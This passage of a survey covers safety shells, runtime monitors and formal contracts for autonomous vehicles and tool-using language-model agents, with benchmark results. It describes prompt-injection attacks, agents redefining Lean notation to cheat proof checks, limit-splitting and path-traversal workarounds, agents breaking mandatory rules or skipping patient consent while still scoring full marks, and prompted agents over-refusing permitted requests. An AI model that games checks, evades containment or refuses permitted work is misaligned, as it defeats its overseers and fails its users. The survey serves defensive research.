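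To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but gives no figures for failures or needless stops. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could for following a painted line, but it is less obvious that they could for deciding whether to abort a landing, which the project listed as a later challenge.

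### Choosing among several driving systems

A fallback that can only brake ends the journey, at least for a while. The Safety Shell of Hanselaar and colleagues first tries to hand over to another complete driving system. Each system, or channel, has its own perception and its own route planner. Ten times a second, the Safety Shell compares every channel's planned path with every channel's picture of the road. For each path, it calculates how much longer the car could follow it and still escape all serious danger by emergency braking. In the simulations, it then applied these rules:

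- If a more preferred channel has at least 1.9 seconds left, switch to it, unless the last switch was less than two seconds ago.
- If the current channel's time has fallen to the limit set for another, safe channel, switch to that channel.
- If the current channel has 0.4 seconds or less and no other channel qualifies, make an emergency stop along the safest available path.

The limits in the second rule come from passenger comfort. From 20 m/s, a car needs 25 metres to stop with emergency braking at 8 m/s² and 57 metres with gentler braking at 3.5 m/s². At 20 m/s it covers the extra 32 metres in 1.6 seconds, so a channel that brakes gently needs to take over about 1.6 seconds before the last moment when emergency braking could still stop the car in time.

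In one simulation, channel 1 placed a pedestrian safely away from the road, while channel 2 correctly detected that the pedestrian was about to cross. When channel 1 had 1.6 seconds left, the Safety Shell kept it in control because the limit for channel 2 was 1.5 seconds. The shell switched to channel 2 a tenth of a second later, and the car continued its journey. The short delay allows time for a channel to correct its plan and for a false alarm to disappear.

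Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. Each cell shows the share of runs with a collision, followed by the share in which the car reached its goal:

| Design | Channel 1 misses a person or car | Channels 1 and 2 both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, no shell | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Second perception system, braking fallback | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| One planner that avoids whatever either perception system reports | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
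| Three perception systems, one planner, fixed safe responses | 0%, 50% | 0%, 50% |
| Safety Shell with two channels | 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Safety Shell with three channels | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

The design with one planner did as well as the two-channel Safety Shell here and needs less equipment. But it had to stop when its planner produced a dangerous path, whereas the Safety Shell could use its other planner. When the second channel reported a pedestrian who did not exist, the design with a braking fallback braked at 8 m/s² and never reached the goal. The Safety Shell always reached the goal, and its peak braking averaged only 0.2 m/s² when the false pedestrian was in the car's lane.

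The perfect scores of the three-channel version warrant some caution because the researchers chose which channels would fail and left the third intact. In real traffic, the benefit depends on how often all three fail together. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no way to measure how different the channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

### No safe fallback, and danger seen too late

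Stopping on a railway crossing is as bad a fallback as stopping in the fast lane of a motorway. Adding channels makes it more likely that one finds a safe path, but the channels can also block each other. At a crowded junction, each channel may judge the others' paths unsafe, leaving the car unable to move. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest two solutions for such cases but haven't tested them. The Safety Shell could give less weight to objects that few channels report, or a remote operator could assess the scene once the car is standing still.

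Late detection is harder to solve. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs v/16 seconds of warning to stop in time, where v is its speed in m/s, so it needs half a second at 8 m/s and about 1.6 seconds at 25 m/s. In one set of simulations, the second channel detected an object between 0.1 and 1.1 seconds before the collision, so at the highest speed braking alone could never have stopped the car in time. The two-channel Safety Shell still avoided more collisions than the design with the braking fallback, because it could steer around the object while braking. Only the designs with a third, unaffected perception system avoided every collision.

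Once a collision is unavoidable, the Safety Shell makes its emergency stop even if another channel's path would do less harm. Choosing between harms would need an ethical rule that the design doesn't yet contain.

### Refusing a tool call

Unlike a car, a language-model agent can usually wait. When ContrAgent rejects a tool call, the agent can try something else, but a bare error message gives it little information about what to change. Because a contract consists of separate tests, a shell can report which one failed and suggest a next step. For the 50-dollar refund, it could reply that the limit is 42 dollars and that the agent may propose a smaller amount or pass the case to a person. Hanselaar and colleagues describe something similar in cars, where some safety checks send the route planner an example of how its path could go wrong and request a new path.

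A good suggestion depends on which half of the contract failed. If the policy service sent invalid data, a smaller refund won't help, so the agent should query the service again or stop.

A helpful refusal can also show the agent a way around the rule. An agent that learns of the 42-dollar limit could split a 50-dollar refund into payments of 42 and 8 dollars, which the refund contract would allow. Other effects of refusals are harder to foresee. In Ray's experiments with hijacked agents, some attacks succeeded only when a shell was blocking calls. A shell therefore needs a limit on retries, after which it ends the session or hands the case to someone else.

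Refusing a call also does not undo earlier calls. Suppose the agent cancels a customer's order and then proposes a refund that is too large. The shell blocks the refund, leaving the customer with neither the goods nor the money. The shop could require an approved refund before any cancellation, or give the shell a trusted way to restore the order. If a search returns something that breaks a contract, the shell could still withhold the result from the model, but after a payment or an email it can only restrict what the agent does next.

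### Passing the decision to a person

A shell can call in a person when a rule needs human judgement or when it has no trusted way to continue. The system must be able to wait safely for the answer. A car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to understand a situation. The rover therefore stops before it asks for a release. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest a remote operator, who would assess a car that has already stopped.

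Waiting is less of a problem for a refund agent, but reviewing its calls takes people's time. If every call that the stricter judge blocked in Ray's experiments had gone to a person, people would have been doing most of the agent's work. False alarms are also more disruptive when only a person can clear them. One stray laser reading in the rover's inner zone would leave it stopped in the corridor until somebody released it.

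### Finding out which component failed

After a crash or an intervention, engineers need to know what to repair. A contract for the whole car, such as "no collisions", can't tell them. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, therefore gave each part of a driving system its own contract. They defined danger as a gap to the car ahead that is shorter than the braking distance plus 1 metre. The main guarantees were:

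- Perception reports the other cars in the correct lane and within 2 metres of their true position.
- The planner recognises danger whenever the reported positions imply it.
- The braking decision applies the brakes whenever the planner recognises danger.

Each part's contract covers only what the part does with the information it receives. If perception reports an empty lane when a vehicle is there, and the car fails to brake for it, perception has breached its contract, but the planner and the braking decision have not. Before the simulations, a program proved that the contracts for the parts and the surroundings together imply the contract for the whole car.

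Goyal and colleagues then ran an existing AI driver, InterFuser, through 144 highway situations in two kinds of weather. It crashed in 62 of the 288 runs. Perception breached its contract in 169 runs, many of which did not end in a crash. To find the breaches that mattered, the researchers looked only at the last unbroken period of danger before each crash. In that period, perception was in breach in 58 cases, the planner in 50 and the braking decision in 45.

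In 51 of the crashes, both perception and at least one of the two later stages had failed, so the method often identifies several faulty parts without showing which one caused the crash. This overlap suggests that better perception alone would not have made this driver safe.

In three crashes, every part of the car met its contract, which pointed to an error in the test. In each, another vehicle changing lanes hit the car from behind and dragged it forward, and the software wrongly counted this as the car driving into something.

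The car could still have stopped in time at some point during the final period of danger in only one of the 62 crashes. A shell that waited for danger in this sense would have braked too late in nearly every case, although the calculation assumes braking at only 4.6 m/s², a rough average from the literature. InterFuser also detects nothing beyond 20 metres, and at that braking rate a car can stop within 20 metres only if it is going slower than about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h).

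The monitors in this study compared InterFuser's estimates with the true positions of all the cars, which only a simulator can supply. On a real road, a shell has to look for disagreements between independent systems instead. The Safety Shell can count how often each channel's plan comes too close to danger. It lowers its preference for the channel each time, and developers can use the same count to spot a new weakness in the channel. Hanselaar and colleagues left this feature out of their simulations because the scenarios were too short for it to matter.

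## Guarantees that hold whatever the AI outputs

A simulation covers only the outputs that an AI component produces during the test. A new version of the model may behave differently, and so may the same model when an attacker controls some of its input text. Engineers can make safety independent of the outputs in two ways. They can prove once, before release, that the shell lets through only permitted effects, whatever it receives, or they can require the AI to supply a proof with every action and have the shell check it.

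### Proving the shell correct once

Moon and Varshney apply the one-time proof behind control envelopes to the software through which language models act, and call this containment verification. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a written specification.

In Dafny, the AI becomes a procedure with no body. Its declaration gives only the type of its result, an action, so the verifier must prove that the safety policy holds for every value of that type. For the refund agent, the proof would have to cover a 50-dollar refund before any approval and a thousand refunds in a row. Formal-methods researchers call this "havoc".

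The proof compares two models of the shell. An abstract model, M, describes what the shell may do, and a detailed model, I, follows the program's own steps. In each step, an action a in state s produces an effect e and a new state s′. The effect can be "nothing happens", which represents a blocked action. The policy is a yes-or-no test on all four, Π(s, a, e, s′), and each model has its own version of it. The theorem has two conditions:

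- Every step of M satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- I refines M. The two start in corresponding states, and whenever I takes a step, M can take a matching step with the same action, after which their states correspond again. If M's step satisfies the policy, so does I's.

Every step of I then satisfies the policy, for any AI. For any run of I, we can build a matching run of M one step at a time, using the same actions. The first condition covers every sequence of actions, so M's run satisfies the policy, and the second condition implies that I's run does too. The proof does not depend on how the AI chose its actions. However, it covers only the effects in the model, so the guarantee applies to the real world only if every real effect corresponds to a modelled one.

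Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent's work as a graph of steps. The model can choose among four kinds of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and may not exceed a fixed number of steps. These rules check a tool's name but not its arguments, so an approved refund tool could pay any amount. The theorem also allows rules about amounts, but someone has to write them and prove that the shell enforces them.

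Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and a small piece of unverified code passes the model's actions to it. When Moon and Varshney fed the finished program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. They believe theirs is the first agent framework verified by proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which appeared a few months earlier, makes a similar claim for a small programming language for agents. Its theorems, checked in the proof language Lean, limit how protected data can influence what other parties see.

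### Tests against empty specifications

A verifier confirms only that a program meets its specification, and any program meets an empty one. The risk of an inadequate specification grows when a language model writes it, because a model that can see the program may just describe what the program does and present that as the policy. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write the specifications and proofs, because the manual work has long kept engineers from verifying larger systems. They gave the model that wrote the policy only a description of the interface and a template for the rules, and they prevented later steps from weakening what it wrote.

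Each specification then had to pass three tests:

- Dafny can read and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- Verification fails when the software strips the proof down to trivial conditions. If it still succeeded, the specification would demand nothing.
- Verification fails when a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof. If it still succeeded, the specification could not tell a correct model of the shell from a faulty one.

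Moon and Varshney ran the process on two agents. They tested each agent both with the program hidden from the model that wrote the policy and with it visible. Every specification passed. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

One of the proofs that passed did not check which documents the second agent read. The agent read documents from an approved list, but the template had fields only for file paths, tool calls and a step count. The model that couldn't see the program used the tool-call field for document reads, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the list" restricted which documents the agent could read. The model that could see the program left that field empty because document reads had no field of their own. The rule is true of an empty record, so Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose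 also testing that every rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

### Making an untrusted party supply the proof

The other approach began with operating systems in the 1990s. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* shows how a kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, can safely accept a program from an untrusted source. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* gives the general method. The receiver uses the program's instructions to compute a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program is safe, then checks that the attached proof establishes the statement. If someone has altered the program or the proof, the check usually fails, but if it passes, the program is still safe. The receiver needs to trust only its own checker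 and policy.

This division of labour works because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Trial division takes 24 attempts to find the prime factors of 8,633, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. The gap is much larger for proofs. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for ordinary mathematics that has 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

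Necula's proof covers a whole program in advance, which isn't feasible for a car's driving software. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) therefore attaches evidence to each action. The paper starts with a laser scanner that picks up reflections from falling snow. A simple monitor that brakes whenever enough laser points are close will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, and a monitor that can recognise snow is too complicated to verify.

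In certified control, the untrusted driving software discards the sensor points it takes for snow and sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and the remaining points. The sensor signs its readings, so the software cannot invent points. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 10 cm wide and 15 cm high. If the software discarded the points from an obstacle within the stopping distance that exceeds both dimensions, it would leave a larger gap, and the monitor would reject the certificate. Snowflakes leave small, scattered gaps, so discarding them does no harm.

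Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. When the researchers made the driving software wrongly discard the reflections from the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The researchers proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, including libraries.

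The guarantee is narrow. A pole thinner than the permitted gap can go undetected, and the car stops for a paper bag just as it does for a rock. It also stops on a clear road if a bug prevents the driving software from producing a valid certificate, which is a serious drawback wherever stopping is dangerous.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend such checks to the most dangerous equipment. Their "provable contracts" run on secure hardware that requires a proof or other evidence before a machine can act. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not start without a proof of safety. They argue that this is the only path to controllable superhuman AI, because a computer has finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. The argument is sound for a mathematical model of a computer, but it does not define "safe"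 in a form that a DNA synthesiser could use. Tegmark and Omohundro also include formal models of hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the idea to language-model agents. With each tool call, the agent sends a proof that the call satisfies the contract to a shell called the Airlock. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. This matters because agents have cheated in a Lean submission system by redefining notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivially true.

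The statement depends on the contract's constraints C, on the agent's view v of the current state, and on a model D of the tool. D(i, s, s′) holds if calling the tool with input i in state s could lead to state s′ at any moment during the call, including through changes from outside. For every state s that fits v and satisfies C, the agent must prove:

(some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)) and (every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C).

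The second half requires every outcome that the tool model allows to be safe, whatever the facts that the agent cannot see. The first half requires the model to allow at least one outcome. Without it, "every outcome is safe" would be automatically true for an input with no allowed outcomes, and the Airlock would run a call whose effects nobody had described.

In the travel contract, three constraints must hold at every moment. Spending commitments, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 euros. Every booked hotel needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, which comes from a language model and prompt that both parties fixed at signing. The passport may go only to the designated consulate. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a session in which the travel agency's agent is untrustworthy:

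| The agent's call | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | The hotel has no recorded rating | Rejected |
| Request a rating for the Belvedere, twice | A rating request breaks no constraint | 5 both times, because the first answer stays on record |
| Request a rating for the Aurora | The same | 8 |
| Book the Aurora for 900 euros | 8 is at least 7, and 900 is at most 2,000 | Booked |
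| Send the passport to an address from a fraudulent email | The address is not the consulate's | Rejected |
| Claim the agency's 300-euro fee | The visa is still pending | Rejected |
| Send the passport to the consulate | The recipient is approved | Sent, and the visa is granted |
| Claim the fee again, with all three nights booked | The trip is arranged and the visa granted | Paid |

The Airlock does not detect the commission or the fraud. In each rejected call the required statement was false, so no valid proof existed.

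The Airlock records each payment's upper limit as spending before it sends the order. Suppose the agent orders two payments of up to 1,200 euros each in quick succession. If the Airlock recorded spending only when receipts arrived, its record would still show zero at the second order, and both payments would go through. With the limits recorded in advance, the second order would bring the total to 2,400 euros, and the agent cannot prove that this stays within the budget.

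A contract can also protect the shell's ability to step in. In another example, an agent runs computing jobs within a budget B. If the bill so far is b, the jobs cost r per minute and a shutdown takes up to h minutes, the contract requires b + rh ≤ B. The term rh is the money reserved for the shutdown, much like the distance reserved for stopping in the braking formula. With a budget of 100 euros, a bill of 80, a rate of 2 euros per minute and a five-minute shutdown, the reserve is 10 euros and the contract holds. At 5 euros per minute, the reserve would be 25 euros and the total 105, so the agent could not prove that a call raising the rate to that level is safe.

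Finding a proof takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. The Airlock therefore keeps running its own control step, in which it waits, corrects the situation or closes the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state that could arise within that limit, and the request expires once the limit has passed.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's protection holds in the world from start to finish, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The Airlock starts to pay the agency only when the goal holds, and if the contract has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. None of the theorem's seven assumptions concerns the agent's intentions or reasoning.

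### What this adds to a list of permissions

Ciliberto and colleagues compare their contract with a conventional shell, which applies fixed rules to each call. In their example, the rule caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. This protects the 2,000-euro budget, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which would cost 1,900 in total. The comparison makes their design look better than it should, because an ordinary shell that kept a running total would also allow those bookings. Almost every proof in the travel contract is a line of arithmetic that the shell could have done itself.

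Proofs are useful when no program can decide in every case whether a call is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues show that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, any test that lets through only safe calls is at least as strict as their requirement. So if no program can decide that requirement in general, every fixed rule that lets through only safe calls also blocks some safe ones. An agent can still run a blocked safe call if it finds a proof. For example, no finite set of rules can approve every harmless script without also approving harmful ones, but an agent may be able to prove that its own ten-line script never touches the customer database. Some harmless scripts will still have no proof, because a proof system is itself a finite set of rules.

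### Who does the work, and what happens without a proof

With containment verification, the shell's builder completes all the proofs before release. The AI only has to choose from the typed list of actions, so the builder can replace the model without a new proof. Under a proof-carrying contract, the builder still has to model the tools and prove that the Airlock's control step keeps the contract, and the agent needs a proof for every call. The Airlock accepts any valid proof, so a separate program can find them. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable modules, with partial proofs included, for common tools such as payments. They have not yet measured how often agents find proofs in time, or what resources this takes.

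The two approaches also differ in the rules they can express. Moon and Varshney's shell has to evaluate each rule itself from the action, its effect and the current state, whereas a proof-carrying contract can contain any precise statement. Neither can prove that an agent's message is honest or that a hotel is pleasant. Ciliberto and colleagues handle such cases by letting the parties agree to treat a fixed model's output as the truth, but the model can be wrong, and a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. The proof establishes only that the recorded rating is high enough.

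If the builder of a verified shell cannot complete the proof, Dafny reports the failure before release, so it doesn't affect customers. If an agent cannot find a proof while it is running, its call does not run, even if the call is harmless. The agent can try another proof or another action. If it never succeeds, the travel contract ends at its deadline and the family gets a refund instead of a trip. This approach suits agents that can wait. A car has only a fraction of a second to act, but certified control can work there because the driving software produces its evidence as a by-product of its normal analysis.

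### What the guarantees take for granted

Both approaches depend on complete mediation, the condition that every effect passes through the shell. Suppose the travel agent had the family's credit card number and used it on a website while the Airlock was waiting. The Airlock's records would either omit the payment and be wrong about the family's spending, or include it and might show a contract that was already broken. If an engineer added such payments to the tool models, every proof would have to allow for a breach during any call, so the agent could prove nothing and the Airlock would reject everything. It is better to remove the agent's access. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in an isolated environment with no network connection, except to the company that runs its language model if the contract allows it. That company then receives everything the agent sees, including the family's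 travel plans.

Mediation also has to prevent the agent from changing a call between the check and the action. If the agent could change the passport's recipient after the Airlock accepted the proof, the proof would not apply to the call the agent makes.

The models of the tools must also be accurate. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves safety for an adversarial language model, but assumes that executing an action has no side effects beyond those in the tool's model. This assumption is plausible for a tool that does one thing, but fails for one that runs any command the agent types, since a single command can read files, change them and send them elsewhere. Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee would have little value with such a tool.

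*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles such commands by observing what they do. Its shell runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and infers what it did from its requests to the operating system. The shell makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then tries to upload the report again with the same command. The shell allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the confidential label has moved with the data. When the shell can't tell whether a script copied data from one file to another, it assumes the script did. This causes some false blocks but avoids missing a leak among the data flows the shell tracks.

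Models of other companies' services are harder to get right. Some payment providers let charges exceed a limit by a small tolerance, so the Airlock must record the limit plus the tolerance. A genuine hotel confirmation establishes only that the booking service issued it. If the hotel later cancels, the family has still received a confirmation but no longer has a room. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each such assumption.

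People are among the trusted parts too. *Agenra* (2026) describes a shell with a verified core that checks each call and uses up an approval when a call needs one. The core confirms that the approval exists, but cannot tell whether the reviewer judged correctly. The designs differ a good deal in what they leave to trust:

| Design | Trusted parts, apart from the policy or contract itself |
|---|---|
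| PocketFlow, verified by Moon and Varshney | The match between modelled and real effects, the code that turns the model's text into actions, Dafny's verifier and compiler |
| Certified control, by Jackson and colleagues | The monitor, the sensors, the low-level controls, the brakes and steering |
| The Airlock, by Ciliberto and colleagues | The proof checker, the Airlock's own program, the tool models, the agent's isolation |
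| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | The operating system's kernel, the tracing and file-copying software, the network filter, the inference of actions, Lean |
| *Agenra* | The Python code that carries calls, the declared sources of data, content scanners, outside tools, human reviewers |

Moon and Varshney's remaining assumption is that the running program matches its specification. They argue that this assumption does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. A more capable agent does not change the match, but it is more likely to find an existing gap between the program and its specification, which is the danger Tegmark and Omohundro describe.

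Both approaches also rely on the contract containing the right requirements. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, and the Airlock would accept a trip that nobody could take. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having an AI system search for such cases before anyone signs, and show them to both parties. PocketFlow's file rule has a similar weakness. As written, it requires every path to begin with the workspace folder's name. The path "/work/../private" begins with "/work", but the two dots lead back out of the folder, so the rule protects the private files only if other software resolves such paths first.

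## Tests of contracts on language-model agents that use tools

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, the contract checker from the refund example, on four benchmarks. One used a live agent that could react when the shell refused a call, and the other three used recorded sessions. Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, which publishes software for enforcing contracts on agents, and ContrAgent was developed from that software.

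### Following a company's procedures

The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests in seven fields, including banking, hotels and healthcare. Each field has a written procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that do not go through. Xiao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, 40 tasks in each field under four conditions:

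| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no shell | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure written into the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

In the hotel tasks, the agent without a procedure let through every forbidden request. Writing the procedure into the prompt stopped most of these, but the agent then refused many requests that the procedure allowed, and the second model was even stricter. ContrAgent rejected only calls that broke a rule, and its reply could name the missing step so that the agent could take it and continue. In healthcare, however, success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent never tried again after a rejection.

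The contracts came from the same published procedures that define which requests the benchmark counts as forbidden. The test therefore measures how well a shell enforces a complete written rulebook, which most organizations do not have.

The averages also hide how much depends on the length of the procedure. Each cell below gives success, then safety:

| Rules in the procedure | No procedure, no shell | Procedure in the prompt | ContrAgent |
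|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93%, 79% | 87%, 100% | 78%, 100% |
| 3–4 | 82%, 44% | 62%, 98% | 77%, 100% |
| 5–6 | 84%, 29% | 73%, 83% | 86%, 100% |
| 7–9 | 90%, 10% | 48%, 90% | 83%, 92% |
| 10 or more | 100%, 0% | 18%, 84% | 100%, 100% |

Prompting was the better choice with one or two rules, because it was just as safe and the agent completed more tasks. But when there were ten or more, the prompted agent refused most of what it should have done.

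The safety gap between prompting and ContrAgent widened when Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The safety of prompting fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent dropped from 90% to 68%, because a shell can stop a weak agent from breaking rules but can't make it better at its tasks.

The contracts did less well in a further test on recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models. They wrongly flagged under 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the models, but they caught only about 75% of unsafe sessions, and only 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements their contracts did not cover. If the contracts had caught only 55% of unsafe sessions in the live test, safety there would have been about 69%, so the live tasks probably suited the contracts better than the recorded ones.

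### Replayed attacks

AgentDojo, the office benchmark with hidden instructions that Ray also used, comes with recorded sessions. Xiao and colleagues replayed sessions from 22 models and checked each tool call before the point where the agent had made it. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it first appeared in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. The shell blocks a call with outside effects if its target, such as a payee or an email address, is untrusted and does not belong to the task. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the shell wrongly interrupted 0.8% of ordinary tasks.

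Most of the attacks that got through never led to a harmful tool call, so a shell that checks tool calls had nothing to block. In the rest, the harmful calls satisfied the contracts.

The contracts use the benchmark's own reference solutions to decide which targets belong to a task. A shell in a real office has no reference solutions, so it would have to allow more targets or block more legitimate ones. Replay also stops at the first block and counts the attack as defeated. A live agent might have tried something else, as Ray's hijacked agents did.

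Xiao and colleagues also report a lower figure, 1.7%, for contracts learned from recordings of the attacks. These contracts contain the attackers' addresses and the planted text, and the test used the same attacks. A shell that already has an attacker's address will block it, so the figure doesn't show how the shell would handle a new attack. Xiao and colleagues present it only as a diagnostic.

On the recordings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ContrAgent can be compared with other defences:

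| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | – |
| ContrAgent, without learning from the attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that looks for planted instructions | 8.0% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools beforehand | 6.8% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |

The tool filter stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and cost no more completed tasks. ContrAgent's advantage here was speed.

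In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed the same GPT-4o recordings with five general rules and no answer key. Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the 123 ordinary sessions. In the banking tasks, they fired in 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the ordinary sessions.

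This problem is largely due to the recordings, which contain no approvals. "No payment without approval" therefore becomes "no payment", which a simple list of forbidden tools could enforce just as well. The recordings also lack timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "at most three transfers in six hours". More specific rules about the source of a payee's details were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. However, an attacker could plant text that defeated a simple version of this check in at least 94% of the sessions it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by tying each value to the lookup that produced it, which did not cause more false alarms.

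### Right outcome, wrong procedure

Contracts can also check agent sessions after they end. R-Judge is a collection of 571 recorded sessions, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for human graders. Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, which again gave ContrAgent an advantage. A system that pairs a Gemini model with a memory of earlier cases scored higher than ContrAgent.

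Many benchmarks grade only the result, so they can miss broken rules. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, gives full marks if the database is correct at the end. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a session that reaches the right result by breaking mandatory rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found at least one broken rule in 48 of 58 τ²-bench sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned full marks.

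Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 such sessions against 37 rules. In the shop tasks, Claude 3.7 got the right result in all four attempts on 59.6% of tasks, but it did not keep every rule all four times on any of them. Nearly all of these sessions broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, though breaking this rule seldom harms anyone. If the rule is left out, Claude 3.7 got the right result and kept every other rule in all four attempts on 59% of shop tasks. In the other two fields, the share still falls when the rules are counted, from 36% to 26% for the airline and from 25% to 19% for the phone company. A less trivial violation occurred in 46% of o4-mini's successful phone-company sessions, where the model acted before looking up how much data the customer had used.

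Newer models also break rules while completing tasks, in a setting where this matters more. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients over long, simulated cases. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcome most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of these successful runs. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest.

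A shell can prevent an agent from acting without consent, as long as consents are recorded. The rule has the same form as "no refund until approval".

### Rules that come with a skill

Many agents now use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that a vendor publishes for a particular job. The instructions often contain rules. For example, one rule from the software company Databricks requires the agent to stop if the company's command-line program is older than a certain version. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for such rules. A language model translates the written rules into a formal policy, and a logic solver then reaches a verdict without a language model by comparing the policy with the recorded tool calls.

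On 152 labelled sessions, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms among 80 harmless sessions. A language model that read the whole session caught 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, two shells that mostly check one call at a time, caught 34 and 40 violations respectively. The comparison favours VIGIL somewhat, because Li and colleagues kept only violations that they could clearly identify in the tool calls.

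VIGIL also checked 216 sessions with published skills. It raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were real violations. In one, an agent kept deploying software although the version check from the Databricks skill had failed. In another, an agent kept resubmitting costly computing jobs because a skill from the chipmaker NVIDIA did not limit retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

Translation caused some of the false alarms. One rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised a false alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. Translation also takes about 4.1 of the 4.4 seconds that VIGIL needs per session, though a company could translate each skill's rules once and store the result.

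The missed violations point to a limit of every shell that works at the level of tool calls. If an agent runs a script, the shell observes one tool call but not what the script does next.

### Checks inside the operating system

A script still has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the shell at this point. It compiles rules into small eBPF programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The checks cover the agent and every program it starts, directly or through a script.

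Suppose a rule forbids an agent to commit code (record it in the project's history) unless the tests have passed since the last change. When the agent changes a source file, the kernel records this, and commits are forbidden until the test program ends without an error. If the agent tries to commit too early, ActPlane ends the program that made the attempt and sends the agent a message listing the tests it has to run. Other rules can refuse an operation before it happens or only send the agent a reminder.

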